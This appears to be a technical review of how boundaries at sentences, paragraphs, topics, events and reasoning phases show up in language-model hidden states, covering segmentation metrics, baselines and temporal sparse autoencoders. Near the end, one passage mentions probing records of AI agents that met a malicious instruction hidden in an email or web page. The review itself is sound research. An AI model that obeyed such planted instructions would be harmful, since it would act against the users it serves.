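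A stricter test uses surrogate series that have the same autocorrelation as the real one but no change points. One can fit an autoregressive model to the hidden states, generate a few hundred surrogates of the same length, and run the detector on each with the same settings. If the detector finds twelve boundaries in an answer and an average of eleven in its surrogates, autocorrelation alone could account for nearly all twelve. One can also use the surrogates to set the penalty, for instance at the level where the detector finds any boundaries in only 5 per cent of them.

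Similarly, Khamesi and colleagues simulated stationary autoregressive series of 10,000 steps and measured how long each detector ran before its first false alarm. They could not do this with the Wikipedia articles, which all contained annotated changes, so the false-alarm rate on real token vectors remains unknown.

Fitting the surrogates is difficult because a real change also creates autocorrelation. The correlation between neighbouring values is 0.66 across the whole worked series, and surrogates with that correlation would wander so much that the real break might no longer stand out. Measured around the two segment means, the correlation is −0.47, but surrogates with that value would vary too little, because the detector has already chosen the segments that leave the smallest errors. If a boundary stands out against both kinds of surrogate, the choice between them doesn't matter, but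 if it stands out only against the second, the evidence for an abrupt change is weak.

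## Do the shifts fall at sentence and paragraph boundaries?

A change point that stands out against series with no change may still fall anywhere in the text. Testing whether change points coincide with sentence ends or paragraph breaks requires comparing their positions with the positions of those boundaries. The result depends on how the comparison scores near misses and on how many change points the detector reports.

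### Scoring the agreement

Precision is the share of detected boundaries that are correct, and recall is the share of true boundaries that the detector finds. F1, from the previous section, combines the two. All three treat a boundary that is one token off as a complete failure. In *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, Pevzner and Hearst (2002) describe two imaginary detectors that both have zero precision and recall, although one narrowly misses both true boundaries and the other misses them by a wide margin and adds false ones. The usual remedy is to count a detected boundary as correct if it lies within a set distance of a true one, say two tokens, and to count each true boundary only once.

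Another score, $P_k$, is the one that Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez used, the share of sentence pairs that a detector wrongly puts in the same segment or in different ones. The sentences in a pair are $k$ apart, and $k$ is normally half the average length of a true segment. Pevzner and Hearst proposed a variant, WindowDiff, which compares the number of boundaries between the two sentences:

$$\text{WindowDiff} = \frac{1}{N-k} \sum_{i=1}^{N-k} \mathbf{1}\big[\,b_{\text{true}}(i, i+k) \ne b_{\text{detected}}(i, i+k)\,\big]$$

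Here $N$ is the number of sentences, $b(i, i+k)$ is the number of boundaries between sentences $i$ and $i+k$, and the bracket equals 1 when the two numbers differ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a text has twelve sentences in three paragraphs of four. The true paragraph boundaries come after sentences 4 and 8, $k$ is 2, and there are ten pairs to check. Five possible results have these scores:

| Detected boundaries after sentence | F1, exact | F1, within one sentence | $P_k$ | WindowDiff |
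|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 only | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4, 5 and 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| every sentence | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Which result is best depends on the score. The third row, which has an extra boundary, does best on exact F1 and $P_k$, while the first does best on F1 with a tolerance. Pevzner and Hearst showed that $P_k$ generally penalises a false boundary about half as much as a missed one, which favours detectors that report too many boundaries. WindowDiff corrects this, but *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) notes that it gives too little weight to errors at the start and end of a text unless one pads both ends.

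According to *Text Segmentation based on Semantic Word Embeddings* (2015), methods that ignore the text tend to score a $P_k$ of about 50 per cent, whether they place no boundaries, place them everywhere or place them at random. The word-based version of TextTiling in the previous section scored between 46 and 60 per cent, so it did no better than guessing. Despite its flaws, $P_k$ remains the most common metric. The survey *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (2024) found it in fifteen recent works, compared with eleven for F1 and five for WindowDiff.

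### Two baselines

Evenly spaced boundaries can score well even though they ignore the text. If sentences average 20 tokens and the tolerance is two tokens on either side, five positions around each true boundary count as correct, so about 25 per cent of evenly spaced boundaries will be right by chance. With a tolerance of five tokens, the figure is 55 per cent, so if half of all change points fell that close to a sentence end, the result would be no better than chance.

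Coen (2025), in *When F1 Fails*, found this problem across eight collections of dialogues. Methods that ignored meaning reached competitive scores as long as they produced about as many boundaries as the annotations did. Changing one method's threshold affected the score more than switching methods. The evenly spaced baseline should therefore have as many boundaries as the detector, and reports should give that number with the score.

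The other baseline cuts at every full stop or newline. In ordinary prose it finds almost every sentence end and goes wrong mainly at abbreviations and decimal points, so a detector that uses hidden states has very little room to improve on it at finding sentence ends. The baseline also helps sort the detector's results. If 25 of 40 change points fall at full stops, punctuation cannot account for the other 15.

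Paragraphs need a stricter comparison, because a paragraph break nearly always follows a sentence end. A detector that responded equally to all sentence ends would find every paragraph break, and in a text with five sentences per paragraph, a fifth of the boundaries it found would be paragraph breaks. A better test is whether the signal is larger at sentence ends that close a paragraph than at other sentence ends.

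### Averaging around known boundaries

Much of the evidence about sentence ends comes from averaging the signal around known sentence ends, without a detector. Researchers align the signal so that the last word of every sentence is at position 0, then average across sentences at each position before and after it. This can reveal an effect far too weak to locate any single boundary.

Suppose a signal has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0, except at the last word of each sentence, where its mean is 0.5. In a text of 20,000 words and 1,000 sentences, the average over the sentence ends would have a standard error of about 0.03, so the peak would be unmistakable in a plot of the averages. But a detector with a threshold of 1.64 would flag only 126 of the sentence ends, along with about 950 other words. Its precision would be 12 per cent and its recall 13 per cent. Picking words at random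 would have a precision of 5 per cent, so the detector would be better than chance but useless for dividing up a text.

### Sentence ends in Qwen3-4B

He and colleagues used this kind of averaging in the most detailed study of sentence ends so far. They ran Qwen3-4B on the Natural Stories corpus, a set of English narratives for which human reading times are available. Each story went into the model as one continuous text with its punctuation. The measures changed at different words:

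| Measure | Pattern around a sentence end | Gain from knowing that a word ends a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Peaks on the first word of the next sentence | Small |
| Cosine distance from the previous word | Peaks on the first word of the next sentence | Small |
| Local intrinsic dimension | Peaks on the last word | Much larger |
| Curvature of the trajectory | Rises just before the last word, lowest on it | Much larger |
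| Curvature from layer to layer | Falls on the last word | Much larger |
| Human reading time | Peaks on the last word | Substantial |

The fifth measure is how sharply a single word's state changes direction as it passes through the layers. A related measure, the length of that path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, showed the same pattern.

The last column comes from pairs of regressions. Last words differ from other words in many respects, and He and colleagues wanted to know whether those differences already explained the effect. Their first regression predicts a measure from three costs of processing a word:

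- Memory cost is the number of grammatical links still open after the word. In "the bees that the keeper fed left", "bees" stays open until "left".
- Integration cost is higher when the word completes links to words further back, with the distance counted in nouns and verbs.
- Semantic mismatch is the cosine distance between the word's vector in a fixed dictionary of word vectors and the average vector of the four words before it.

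The regression also includes the word's position and its story. A second regression adds a variable for whether the word ends a sentence. He and colleagues compared the two fits with Akaike's criterion, which penalizes the extra variable, and found that the new variable improved the fit for every measure. The large gains for dimension and curvature mean that the shape of the trajectory changes at sentence ends in ways that the three costs don't explain. Surprisal, by contrast, depended mostly on semantic mismatch.

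This comparison puts surprisal and cosine distance at a disadvantage. The yes-or-no variable marks the last word of a sentence, but these two measures peak on the first word of the next sentence, which it doesn't mark. On the last word, both were lower than expected from the other predictors. A variable for the first word of a sentence might have added much more, so the small gains are weak evidence that surprisal and cosine distance are insensitive to sentence boundaries.

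The drop in curvature may also come partly from how He and colleagues computed the states. They averaged each word's state over its tokens and any attached punctuation, so the last word of a sentence always has at least two tokens to average, whereas most words inside a sentence have only one. Averaging two perpendicular vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length 0.71. If the states of all tokens were perpendicular and equally long, the curvature would be 1.50 in the middle of a sentence, 1.58 just before the last word, 1.33 on the last word and 1.58 just after it. He and colleagues found a similar rise followed by a sharp dip, but nothing in this example depends on sentence structure. Real states are not perpendicular, so the calculation doesn't show how much of the effect comes from averaging. Comparing last words with words followed by a comma would help to determine this.

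He and colleagues see the three costs as part of an explanation of why sentences end where they do. In their account, the costs build up as pressure, and a sentence is likely to end once the pressure is high and no grammatical link is open. They tested this in two further ways:

- In a simulation based on this rule, segments averaged about 22 tokens. Their lengths varied less than in a control that ended segments with a fixed probability (standard deviations of 14.2 and 18.5).
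- In an existing experiment, 50 people had listened to 97 extracts of spontaneous speech and marked where they heard a boundary. An increase of one standard deviation in memory cost multiplied the odds of a mark by 0.69. The corresponding figures were 1.09 for integration cost and 1.16 for semantic mismatch. These effects remained after allowing for grammar and prosody.

The listening data support the account for people. The simulation is weaker evidence about language models, because it is designed to reset the pressure at every boundary. He and colleagues also point out that their language-model results come from a single model and only written English stories. The analysis is correlational, and the variable for sentence ends may reflect other, unmeasured properties of the last words in sentences.

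### One boundary, several positions

The measures place the boundary one word apart. Cosine distance peaks on the first word of the new sentence, which puts the change between the two sentences, while dimension and curvature single out the word before. A detector based on curvature could therefore find every sentence end and still score zero if the reference boundaries are placed at first words and only exact matches count. Comparing signals requires either a tolerance of at least one word or a separate correction for each signal.

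The position is even less certain at the level of tokens. The paragraph break in the honeybee text consists of the tokens "way", a full stop, a double newline and "In". Word averages merge the first two, so they can't show whether the dimension peaks at "way" or at the full stop. An experiment that replaces a single hidden state could therefore miss the effect by replacing the state at the wrong token.

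The measures also become available at different times. A surprisal peak on the first word, "In", reflects the model's state one token earlier, at the double newline. The curvature at the last word requires the state at the following word, so during generation one can compute it only after the new sentence has begun.

### Sentence structure or the full stop?

Sentences in written English normally end with a full stop, so a jump in the hidden states there may come from the punctuation token alone. To separate the effect of the punctuation from that of the sentence ending, an experiment has to change one without the other.

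Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, looked for the effect of sentence boundaries in models' predictions. They had GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B predict the next word of English and Chinese articles from 100 words of context. They then removed, shuffled or randomly replaced all but the last few words of that context and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The change shrank as they left more words intact, and it dropped sharply once the intact words reached back to the start of the current sentence, so words from earlier sentences mattered less than their distance alone would suggest.

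When Liu and Ding deleted the last punctuation mark from the text, this boundary effect almost disappeared. Replacing nouns and verbs with random ones made the sentences meaningless but kept the punctuation, and this only weakened the effect. They also tested boundaries within sentences, marked by a comma and a conjunction such as "and" or "but". In Chinese both models showed a clear effect, but in English it was weak for Qwen2.5 and absent for GPT-2. Deleting the comma reduced the effect further. Liu and Ding suggest that models learn to treat a comma as a stronger boundary in Chinese because a complete sentence follows it more often than in English.

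These results suggest that the weight models give to earlier text depends mainly on punctuation. The main boundary effect was about the same in Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, although Liu and Ding did not repeat the deletion test on the larger ones.

An earlier study nevertheless found a boundary effect in text without punctuation. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, removed all punctuation and capital letters and joined five unrelated 12-word sentences into one sequence. They replaced one word at a time and measured how much the model's internal activity changed at each later word. In the later layers of GPT-2, the replaced word had less influence on a word at the same distance if a sentence boundary lay between them. Their measure of this drop rose from 0.003 in the first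 layer to 0.074 in the last, and it stayed close to zero in an untrained copy of the model. LLaMA, a larger model, showed a similar pattern.

To exclude simpler explanations, Skrill and Norman-Haignere used only single-token words, because the last words of sentences otherwise had slightly more tokens than average. They also chose replacements that changed the model's input vector by the same amount at every position. The unrelated sentences could have exaggerated the effect, since the topic changed at every boundary. The effect was somewhat smaller in continuous paragraphs but still present.

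The two studies may differ because a missing full stop is informative only when the rest of the text is punctuated. Liu and Ding deleted one mark from an otherwise punctuated text, so its absence suggested that the sentence was still going on. In a text without any punctuation, the model has to rely on grammar and meaning. The studies also measured different things. Liu and Ding recorded only the effect on the next word, and a boundary could affect the later layers without affecting the next word much. Most plausibly, models use punctuation when it is available and can partly reconstruct sentence boundaries when it is not.

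Neither study measured the distance between successive hidden states, so they do not show how much of a jump at a sentence end comes from the punctuation token. Barenholtz's finding about connectives such as "and" and "that" is weak evidence that grammar plays some part, since these words are not punctuation. But connectives are also a distinctive group of tokens, so token identity could contribute there too.

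Keeping the token and changing its role would be a more direct test than deleting it. The full stop in "Dr. Hive keeps bees" does not end a sentence, while the one after "way" in the honeybee text does. If the hidden state moves equally far at both kinds of full stop, the token is enough to explain the jump. If it moves farther at the real sentence ends, the model is responding to more than the punctuation.

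### Paragraph breaks

There is much less evidence on paragraph breaks. Skrill and Norman-Haignere had ChatGPT write texts with three paragraphs of three 12-word sentences each, and repeated their experiment on GPT-2. The influence of earlier words fell no more at paragraph breaks than at other sentence ends, which counts against a simple hierarchy in which larger units of text have stronger boundaries. However, the generated paragraphs often continued the same topic, and the researchers had removed the tokens that mark structure. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens at a double newline, or when a model writes the text itself.

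Pochinkov and colleagues kept the newlines and found information about the next paragraph at the paragraph break. This shows that the break is an unusual position, but not that the hidden state changes more there than at a full stop, because a small change in the right direction can add new information.

### Shifts at stock phrases

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write 128 tokens about each of their 1,024 image captions. They measured how well its hidden states matched the vision model's, which they call alignment. Alignment changed most sharply around phrases such as "Okay, the user wants" and "Let me recall what I know", which contain no information about any particular scene.

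To test whether such a phrase could cause the change, Wang and colleagues switched off the model's thinking mode, so that it described the scene without reasoning first, and inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of each answer. Alignment spiked at the inserted phrase, before the text had mentioned anything specific to the scene. They interpret the spike as a sign that the phrase moves the model into a state where it recalls relevant knowledge.

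A simpler explanation could also account for at least part of the spike. The score compares the states of all 1,024 answers at the same token position. Normally the answers have different words there, and much of the variation between their states comes from those words. With the inserted phrase, every answer has the same words up to that point, so the states can differ only because of the captions. This alone could bring the similarities between the states closer to those between the images. Inserting a neutral sentence of the same length, such as one about the weather, would show whether recalling contributes to the spike.

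Shifts could occur at sentence ends without showing in these curves, because Wang and colleagues averaged over answers by token number. Qwen3-14B tends to open its answers with the same phrases, so these fall at similar positions and remain visible in the average. Later sentence ends fall at different positions, such as token 40 in one answer and token 47 in another, so averaging blurs any shifts there.

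The same caution applies to the finding that information about the scene is spread over the whole answer. Averaging each answer's states over all 128 tokens gave an alignment of 0.41, while the best single position reached only 0.29. If the information were concentrated at sentence ends, no fixed token position would capture it, because sentences end at different positions in each answer. Lining up the states by the first, second and third sentence end of each answer would test this, and the same recordings would show whether the score shifts there.

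## Topic and event boundaries: separating lasting context from the current token

Topics and scenes rarely end with a distinctive punctuation mark. To find their boundaries in hidden states, a detector has to use the part of each state that stays the same until the topic or scene changes. But each state also contains information about the current token, which changes at every step.

Suppose that each hidden state is the sum of a topic vector of length 1 and a word vector of length 2, and that all these vectors are perpendicular. The hidden states for two different words have a cosine similarity of 0.2 if the words share a topic and 0 if they don't, while those for the same word in two different topics have a similarity of 0.8. Without the word vectors, the similarity would be 1 within a topic and 0 between topics. Sentence structure also makes topic changes harder to detect, because they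 have to stand out from the large step that He and colleagues found at the start of new sentences.

Standard sparse autoencoders split each token's state into separate features, processing each token on its own. Lubana and colleagues point out that the training objective sums one error and one sparsity penalty per token, which amounts to assuming that the features at different tokens are independent. A feature for bees could still follow the topic by staying active at every token of the honeybee text, but nothing in the training encourages this. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that features for concepts commonly activate at scattered positions.

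### Predicting each state from earlier ones

Temporal Feature Analysis, which Lubana and colleagues developed to deal with this problem, writes each hidden state as the sum of two parts:

$$h_t \approx D z^{p}_t + D z^{n}_t$$

The columns of the dictionary $D$ are the directions of the features. The predictable code $z^p_t$ and the novel code $z^n_t$ list how strongly each feature is active. To compute the predictable code, the method first encodes every state as $v_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top h_j)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. An attention layer then compares $v_t$ with the earlier encodings and mixes them. Leaving out the layer's internal matrices and a rescaling step, the result is

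$$z^{p}_t = \sum_{j<t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j$$

The novel code is an ordinary sparse code for whatever remains:

$$z^{n}_t = \mathrm{TopK}\big(D^\top (h_t - D z^{p}_t)\big)$$

TopK keeps the largest few values and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between the hidden state and the sum of both parts. At "shiver" in the honeybee text, the predictable code might draw on "winter", "colony" and "cluster", and the novel code would add the information about shivering.

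The "predictable" component is not entirely predictable from earlier tokens, because the weights $\alpha_{tj}$, like the projections described earlier, depend on the current state. This dependence may help at boundaries, since the attention can shift to a new topic after only one or two of its tokens. Lubana and colleagues did not measure how quickly it shifts.

The method was trained on a billion hidden states from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. On web text, the predictable part made up about 80 per cent of the reconstruction by length but alone explained only 17 per cent of the variance, while the novel part alone explained 66 per cent. The predictable part probably includes the direction that all hidden states share, since it is long but varies little.

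A further analysis separated the slow fluctuations of the hidden states from the fast ones with a Fourier transform. Lubana and colleagues then measured how well the pattern of similarities between tokens in each code matched the pattern in the slow and the fast part, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Code | Match with slow part | Match with fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
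| Standard sparse autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The method therefore does separate slow from fast information. Whether the slow part changes at event boundaries is a separate matter.

### Events in short stories

For their main test of event boundaries, Lubana and colleagues gave GPT-5 three examples and had it write 50 stories with suddenly changing events, most under 150 tokens. GPT-5 also labelled where each event began and ended, and the researchers checked that the labels looked right. They then computed the cosine similarity between the codes of every pair of tokens in a story.

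The predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, which produced clear blocks along the diagonal of the similarity maps. Similarities were generally low for the novel codes and the standard sparse autoencoders. When the researchers added noise to the hidden states, the blocks in the predictable codes merged into larger ones. They take this as a sign that the codes reflect both events and the smaller events within them.

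They also applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar tokens or groups, to very simple stories of up to 100 tokens from the TinyStories collection. With the predictable codes, the clusters were mostly runs of neighbouring tokens that seemed to correspond to events. Standard sparse autoencoders produced clusters of related words instead. The clustering algorithm has no information about token order, so the runs must come from the codes. But the researchers judged the match with events by eye, and the number of clusters depends on the distance cut-off, which they set at 0.2.

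Similar blocks appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, but the comparison with standard autoencoders is unreliable there because those autoencoders had not finished training. In a deeper layer of Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context that the model does not need for the next token. If so, topic boundaries should be easiest to find in the middle layers.

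### Slow features assigned in advance

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the attention layer and simply reserve 20 per cent of an autoencoder's features for lasting information before training starts. Let $z_t$ be the activations of these "high-level" features. An extra term in the training loss makes them similar at neighbouring tokens:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(z_t,\, z_{t-1})}}{\sum_{i} e^{\cos(z_t,\, z^{(i)}_{t-1})}}$$

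The sum runs over the true previous token and tokens from other samples in the same training batch. The loss is low when $z_t$ is more similar to its own predecessor than to the others. Without those other tokens, features that never changed would also give a low loss. This loss does not constrain the remaining 80 per cent of the features, which encode whatever the high-level ones leave out.

Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one sequence, and plotted the eight most active features in Gemma-2-2B. Different features switched on and off where one text ended and the next began, but some stayed active in later, unrelated texts. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model itself retains the earlier context. This would limit boundary detection, because even a perfect reading of the topic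 information would contain traces of the previous topic.

Assigning features to the high-level group in advance doesn't guarantee that they will change more slowly than the rest. Bhalla and colleagues measured the largest jump each feature made between neighbouring tokens, relative to the jump in the hidden state. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, they found 0.09 for the high-level features and 0.17 for the rest. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on this model and found the opposite order, with 0.18 for the high-level features and 0.11 for the rest. On Gemma-2-2B, both teams found 0.10 for the high-level features and 0.15 for the rest. The result on Pythia-160M evidently depends on details of training.

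### A decay rate for every feature

Luo and colleagues let training determine how long each feature lasts. They first checked whether the features of standard autoencoders persist, by measuring how strongly later hidden states still pointed in a feature's direction after it had been active. According to their fitted curves, about a quarter of the effect at the next token remains after 64 tokens in ordinary documents, but only 2 to 3 per cent remains in texts assembled from sentences of different documents. Hidden states therefore contain lasting information, which depends on the text having a continuous subject.

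Their Persistent Sparse Autoencoder computes a sparse activation $a_{j,t}$ for every feature $j$, as usual, and then updates a running state:

$$u_{j,t} = \lambda_j\, u_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_{j,t}$$

This is the leaky average that Staub and colleagues applied to whole hidden states, but with a separate memory $\lambda_j$ for each feature. The autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state from $u$, not $a$. Training raises a feature's $\lambda_j$ if keeping its past value helps reconstruct later states.

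Take the words "winter the colony" from the honeybee text, and suppose that a feature for bees in winter has an activation of 1 at "winter", 0 at "the" and 1 at "colony". Starting from zero, a slow version of the feature with $\lambda = 0.9$ and a fast version with $\lambda = 0.1$ develop as follows:

| Token | Activation | Slow state | Fast state |
|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
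| the | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| colony | 1 | 0.181 | 0.909 |

At "colony", the slow state is $0.9 \times 0.090 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.181$. The fast state nearly vanishes at "the", but the slow state loses only a tenth of its value there and grows again at the next relevant word, so scattered activations can add up to a steady signal for the topic.

Most features were fast. In Pythia-160M the median $\lambda$ was about 0.13, and only one feature in twenty exceeded roughly 0.44. Luo and colleagues call the top 1 per cent slow, which gives 164 features. Even these decay quickly. Among the slow features they list, the highest values are 0.70 for Pythia-160M and 0.92 for Gemma-2-2B, which correspond to half-lives of about two and eight tokens. A topic that lasts 200 tokens can remain in the slow states only if the features keep reactivating. Features seem to decay more slowly in larger models, as the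 median $\lambda$ rose to 0.34 in Pythia-12B.

The slow features also depend on the type of token. They activate more often than expected at punctuation marks and conjunctions, while fast features activate more often at nouns. If much of the new information enters the slow states at punctuation, these states may appear to change at a full stop or comma even when the topic changed at a different word.

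### Four subjects in one sequence

To see whether the slow states follow the subject, Luo and colleagues joined four sentences from exam questions, on biology, physics, business ethics and politics. They subtracted the mean over the sequence and compared the average similarity of tokens from the same sentence with that of tokens from different sentences. The differences for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Representation | Similarity within minus across subjects |
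|---|---|
| Slow states of the Persistent autoencoder | 0.57 |
| High-level features of the Temporal autoencoder | 0.14 |
| Activations of the same slow features, before averaging | 0.03 |

This was a single sequence, so it can only illustrate the effect. A second test used many sequences, each joined from equally long segments on different subjects, and trained a linear probe to name the subject at every token. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a token from the right subject above a token from another one, so guessing gives 0.5. Luo and colleagues tested the probe on documents that it had not seen in training, with these results for Gemma-2-2B:

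| Features available to the probe | 1% of features | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent autoencoder, slowest first | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Persistent autoencoder, random order | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Standard autoencoder, random order | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Standard autoencoder, running average with λ = 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Standard autoencoder, running average with λ = 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

The Persistent autoencoder concentrates information about the subject in very few features, and its decay rates identify those features without labels, which is useful for interpreting a model. But a plain running average over all the features of an ordinary autoencoder has the best score in the table. Averaging ruins the reconstruction of the hidden states, but detecting topic changes doesn't require reconstruction, so the running average should be the baseline for that task. Its score falls again at $\lambda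 = 0.99$, presumably because the average then contains too much of the previous segment.

### Blocks that come from averaging

A running average makes neighbouring tokens alike whatever the text is about, and this can produce a difference like the one in the four-sentence test. Suppose a sequence has four segments of 30 tokens each and the activations of the slow features are pure noise. With $\lambda = 0.9$, two states $d$ tokens apart have an expected similarity of about $0.9^d$. Tokens in the same segment are closer together on average than tokens in different ones, so after the mean of the sequence is subtracted, the average similarity is about 0.32 within segments and −0.12 across them. This gap of 0.44 does not depend on the subjects, and the same gap would appear if the boundaries were drawn anywhere else. With $\lambda = 0.8$ it would still be 0.24.

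Averaging would have widened the gap in any case, so the step from 0.03 to 0.57 is weaker evidence than it looks. The observed 0.57 is not necessarily an artefact, though. The decay rates of the slow features vary, many are lower than 0.9, and the probe results confirm that the states contain real information about the subject.

The problem also affects the story test by Lubana and colleagues. Neighbouring tokens will have similar predictable codes if those codes mix the same earlier tokens, and tokens in the same event are usually neighbours. A fairer test would compare only pairs that are equally far apart, as Baldassano and colleagues did for brain recordings. In the noise example, the gap would then disappear. Stories that consist of one long event would also be a useful control, since their similarity maps should have no blocks.

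In a better-controlled experiment, Luo and colleagues followed a 256-token segment with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. Both versions contain a break between documents, so they differ only in whether the subject changes. For each feature active in the first segment, they looked at its "partners", the eight features that most often activate near it. The partners were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. Randomly chosen features with similar activity and decay rates showed no difference. The same design would suit boundary detection, since a good topic detector should respond when the new document changes the subject and mostly ignore the break when it doesn't.

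### Slow signals report a change late

Averaging also delays the response to a change. Suppose a feature for the old topic has an activation of 1 until the boundary and 0 afterwards, and a feature for the new topic does the reverse. With $\lambda = 0.9$, after $n$ tokens of the new topic, the old feature's state is $0.9^n$ and the new feature's state is $1 - 0.9^n$. The new feature's state overtakes the old one's at the seventh token. This delay hardly matters for a topic of several hundred tokens, but in a story of 150 tokens with five events, it would be almost a quarter of the average event's length.

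A threshold on the distance between consecutive states would also miss the topic change in the slow states, because the change is too smooth. The cosine distance to the previous state is only 0.006 at the first token of the new topic and never rises above 0.01 at later tokens. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the distance at the first token is 0.89, but every unusual word also causes a jump. A detector that fits segments with constant means could find the topic change in the slow states, though it would tend to place the boundary a few tokens late. Also averaging backwards from the end can correct this delay, but only once the text is finished.

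Such a delay barely affects the probe's score. If segments are 250 tokens long and the slow states encode the wrong subject for the first seven tokens of each, they still give the probe the right information for 97 per cent of the text. A high score for identifying the subject is therefore weak evidence that the boundary can be located precisely.

### From blocks to scored boundaries

None of these experiments turned the codes into a list of boundaries and scored it. The most direct test would be to run a kernel detector on the predictable codes or slow states and compare its boundaries with the annotated ones. New events in the GPT-5 stories presumably start at new sentences, so the test would also need to compare event boundaries with ordinary sentence ends, as with paragraph breaks.

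*Zero-Shot Cue-Grounded Topic Segmentation of Spoken Documents* (2026) is a useful template for such a test, although its methods use transcripts and audio rather than hidden states. It uses both artificial sequences of unrelated meeting excerpts and natural recordings with annotated topics. Its F1 score counts a predicted boundary as correct if it falls within two sentences of a true one.

Testing on natural texts matters because changes are unusually easy to detect in spliced texts and in stories written to change suddenly. At a splice, the subject, vocabulary, style and often the format change at the same token. The kernel detector of Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez made far more errors on Wikipedia articles than on joined passages. Even Wikipedia is fairly tidy, with explicit sections. *SegNSP* (2026) contrasts these with municipal meeting minutes, where a change of topic is often implicit in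 procedural language or in a list.

### Events in stories that models wrote

Generated stories are also messier than spliced texts. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 500 stories from each of four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, using the prompt "Write a long story". A version of GPT-6 then marked 23,355 main events, or about 12 per story, defined as developments that change a character, a relationship or the world of the story. On a sample of 30 stories, at least two of the three human annotators agreed with 91.9 per cent of its choices.

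The average gap between neighbouring events was 4.6 per cent of the story's length. With about eleven gaps per story, roughly half of the text belongs to no main event. In a splice, each segment starts where the last one stops. In these stories, some description or minor action separates one event from the next, so it isn't obvious where to place a single boundary between them.

Jung and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states at the ends of the annotated events to predict what kinds of change later events would bring. In all four models, the probes did better than predictions based on the overall frequency of each kind, for at least the next four events. For the next event, they also beat predictors that used only the text so far, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. For events further ahead, they had no significant advantage over the text-based predictors. Some information about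 the next event is therefore easier to read from the state at the end of the current one than from the text. However, the study did not look for boundaries in the hidden states, and these results don't show that the state changes abruptly where an event ends.

Lubana and colleagues applied their method to the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chats and found that the predictable codes of user and assistant tokens formed separate regions. This division is real and occurs in natural material, but the chat format marks it explicitly. Luo and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2B on records of AI agents that had encountered a malicious instruction in an email or web page but had not followed it. A probe on the slow states could still distinguish these records from harmless ones hundreds of tokens after the instruction, when the accuracy of probes on fast states had fallen towards chance. Slow features can evidently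 preserve useful context in realistic text, but the experiment did not test whether they mark where that context begins or ends.

Jung and colleagues saved the hidden states of every layer at possible sentence ends while the models were writing stories. These data could be used to test directly whether the slow part of the state changes more between two sentences when an event ends between them than when the event continues. Pairs of sentences the same distance apart within an event would be the control.

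## Discrete phases or continuous movement: the evidence from reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. On a mathematics problem, the trace may include a restatement of the question, a plan, calculations, doubts about a result and a check of it. The hidden state might go through matching phases, but change points alone would not show this. The state would have to move in one characteristic way for a while, switch to another, and perhaps return to the first later. Three studies have looked for such phases with the same kind of statistical model. Two concluded that they exist, and the third concluded that reasoning is continuous.

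### One rule of movement per regime

The model is a switching linear dynamical system. It assumes that one of $K$ unobserved regimes governs each step of the trajectory, and that each regime has its own linear rule for the next state. If $x_t$ is the hidden state, usually compressed to a few dozen coordinates, and $z_t$ is the regime, then

$$x_{t+1} = A_{z_t} x_t + b_{z_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad P(z_{t+1} = j \mid z_t = i) = T_{ij}$$

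The matrix $A$, the vector $b$ and the size of the noise $\varepsilon$ depend on the current regime. The matrix $T$ contains the probability of moving from each regime to each other one. A change point is a position where $z$ changes.

In a simple example, the state has one coordinate and two regimes. While the model calculates, the state follows $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t$, which pulls it towards 0. While the model checks its work, the state follows $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + 2$, which pulls it towards 4. If the model starts checking when the state is at 0, the next values are 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, apart from noise. A detector that fits constant means might split this rise into several segments, even though the rule changed only once.

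Nobody knows the rules or the regimes in advance, so researchers estimate both by expectation-maximisation. Like the algorithm Baldassano and colleagues used on brain recordings, it alternates between computing the probability of each regime at each position and refitting the regimes. Here, it refits each rule by a regression weighted by those probabilities and updates $T$ from the expected number of switches.

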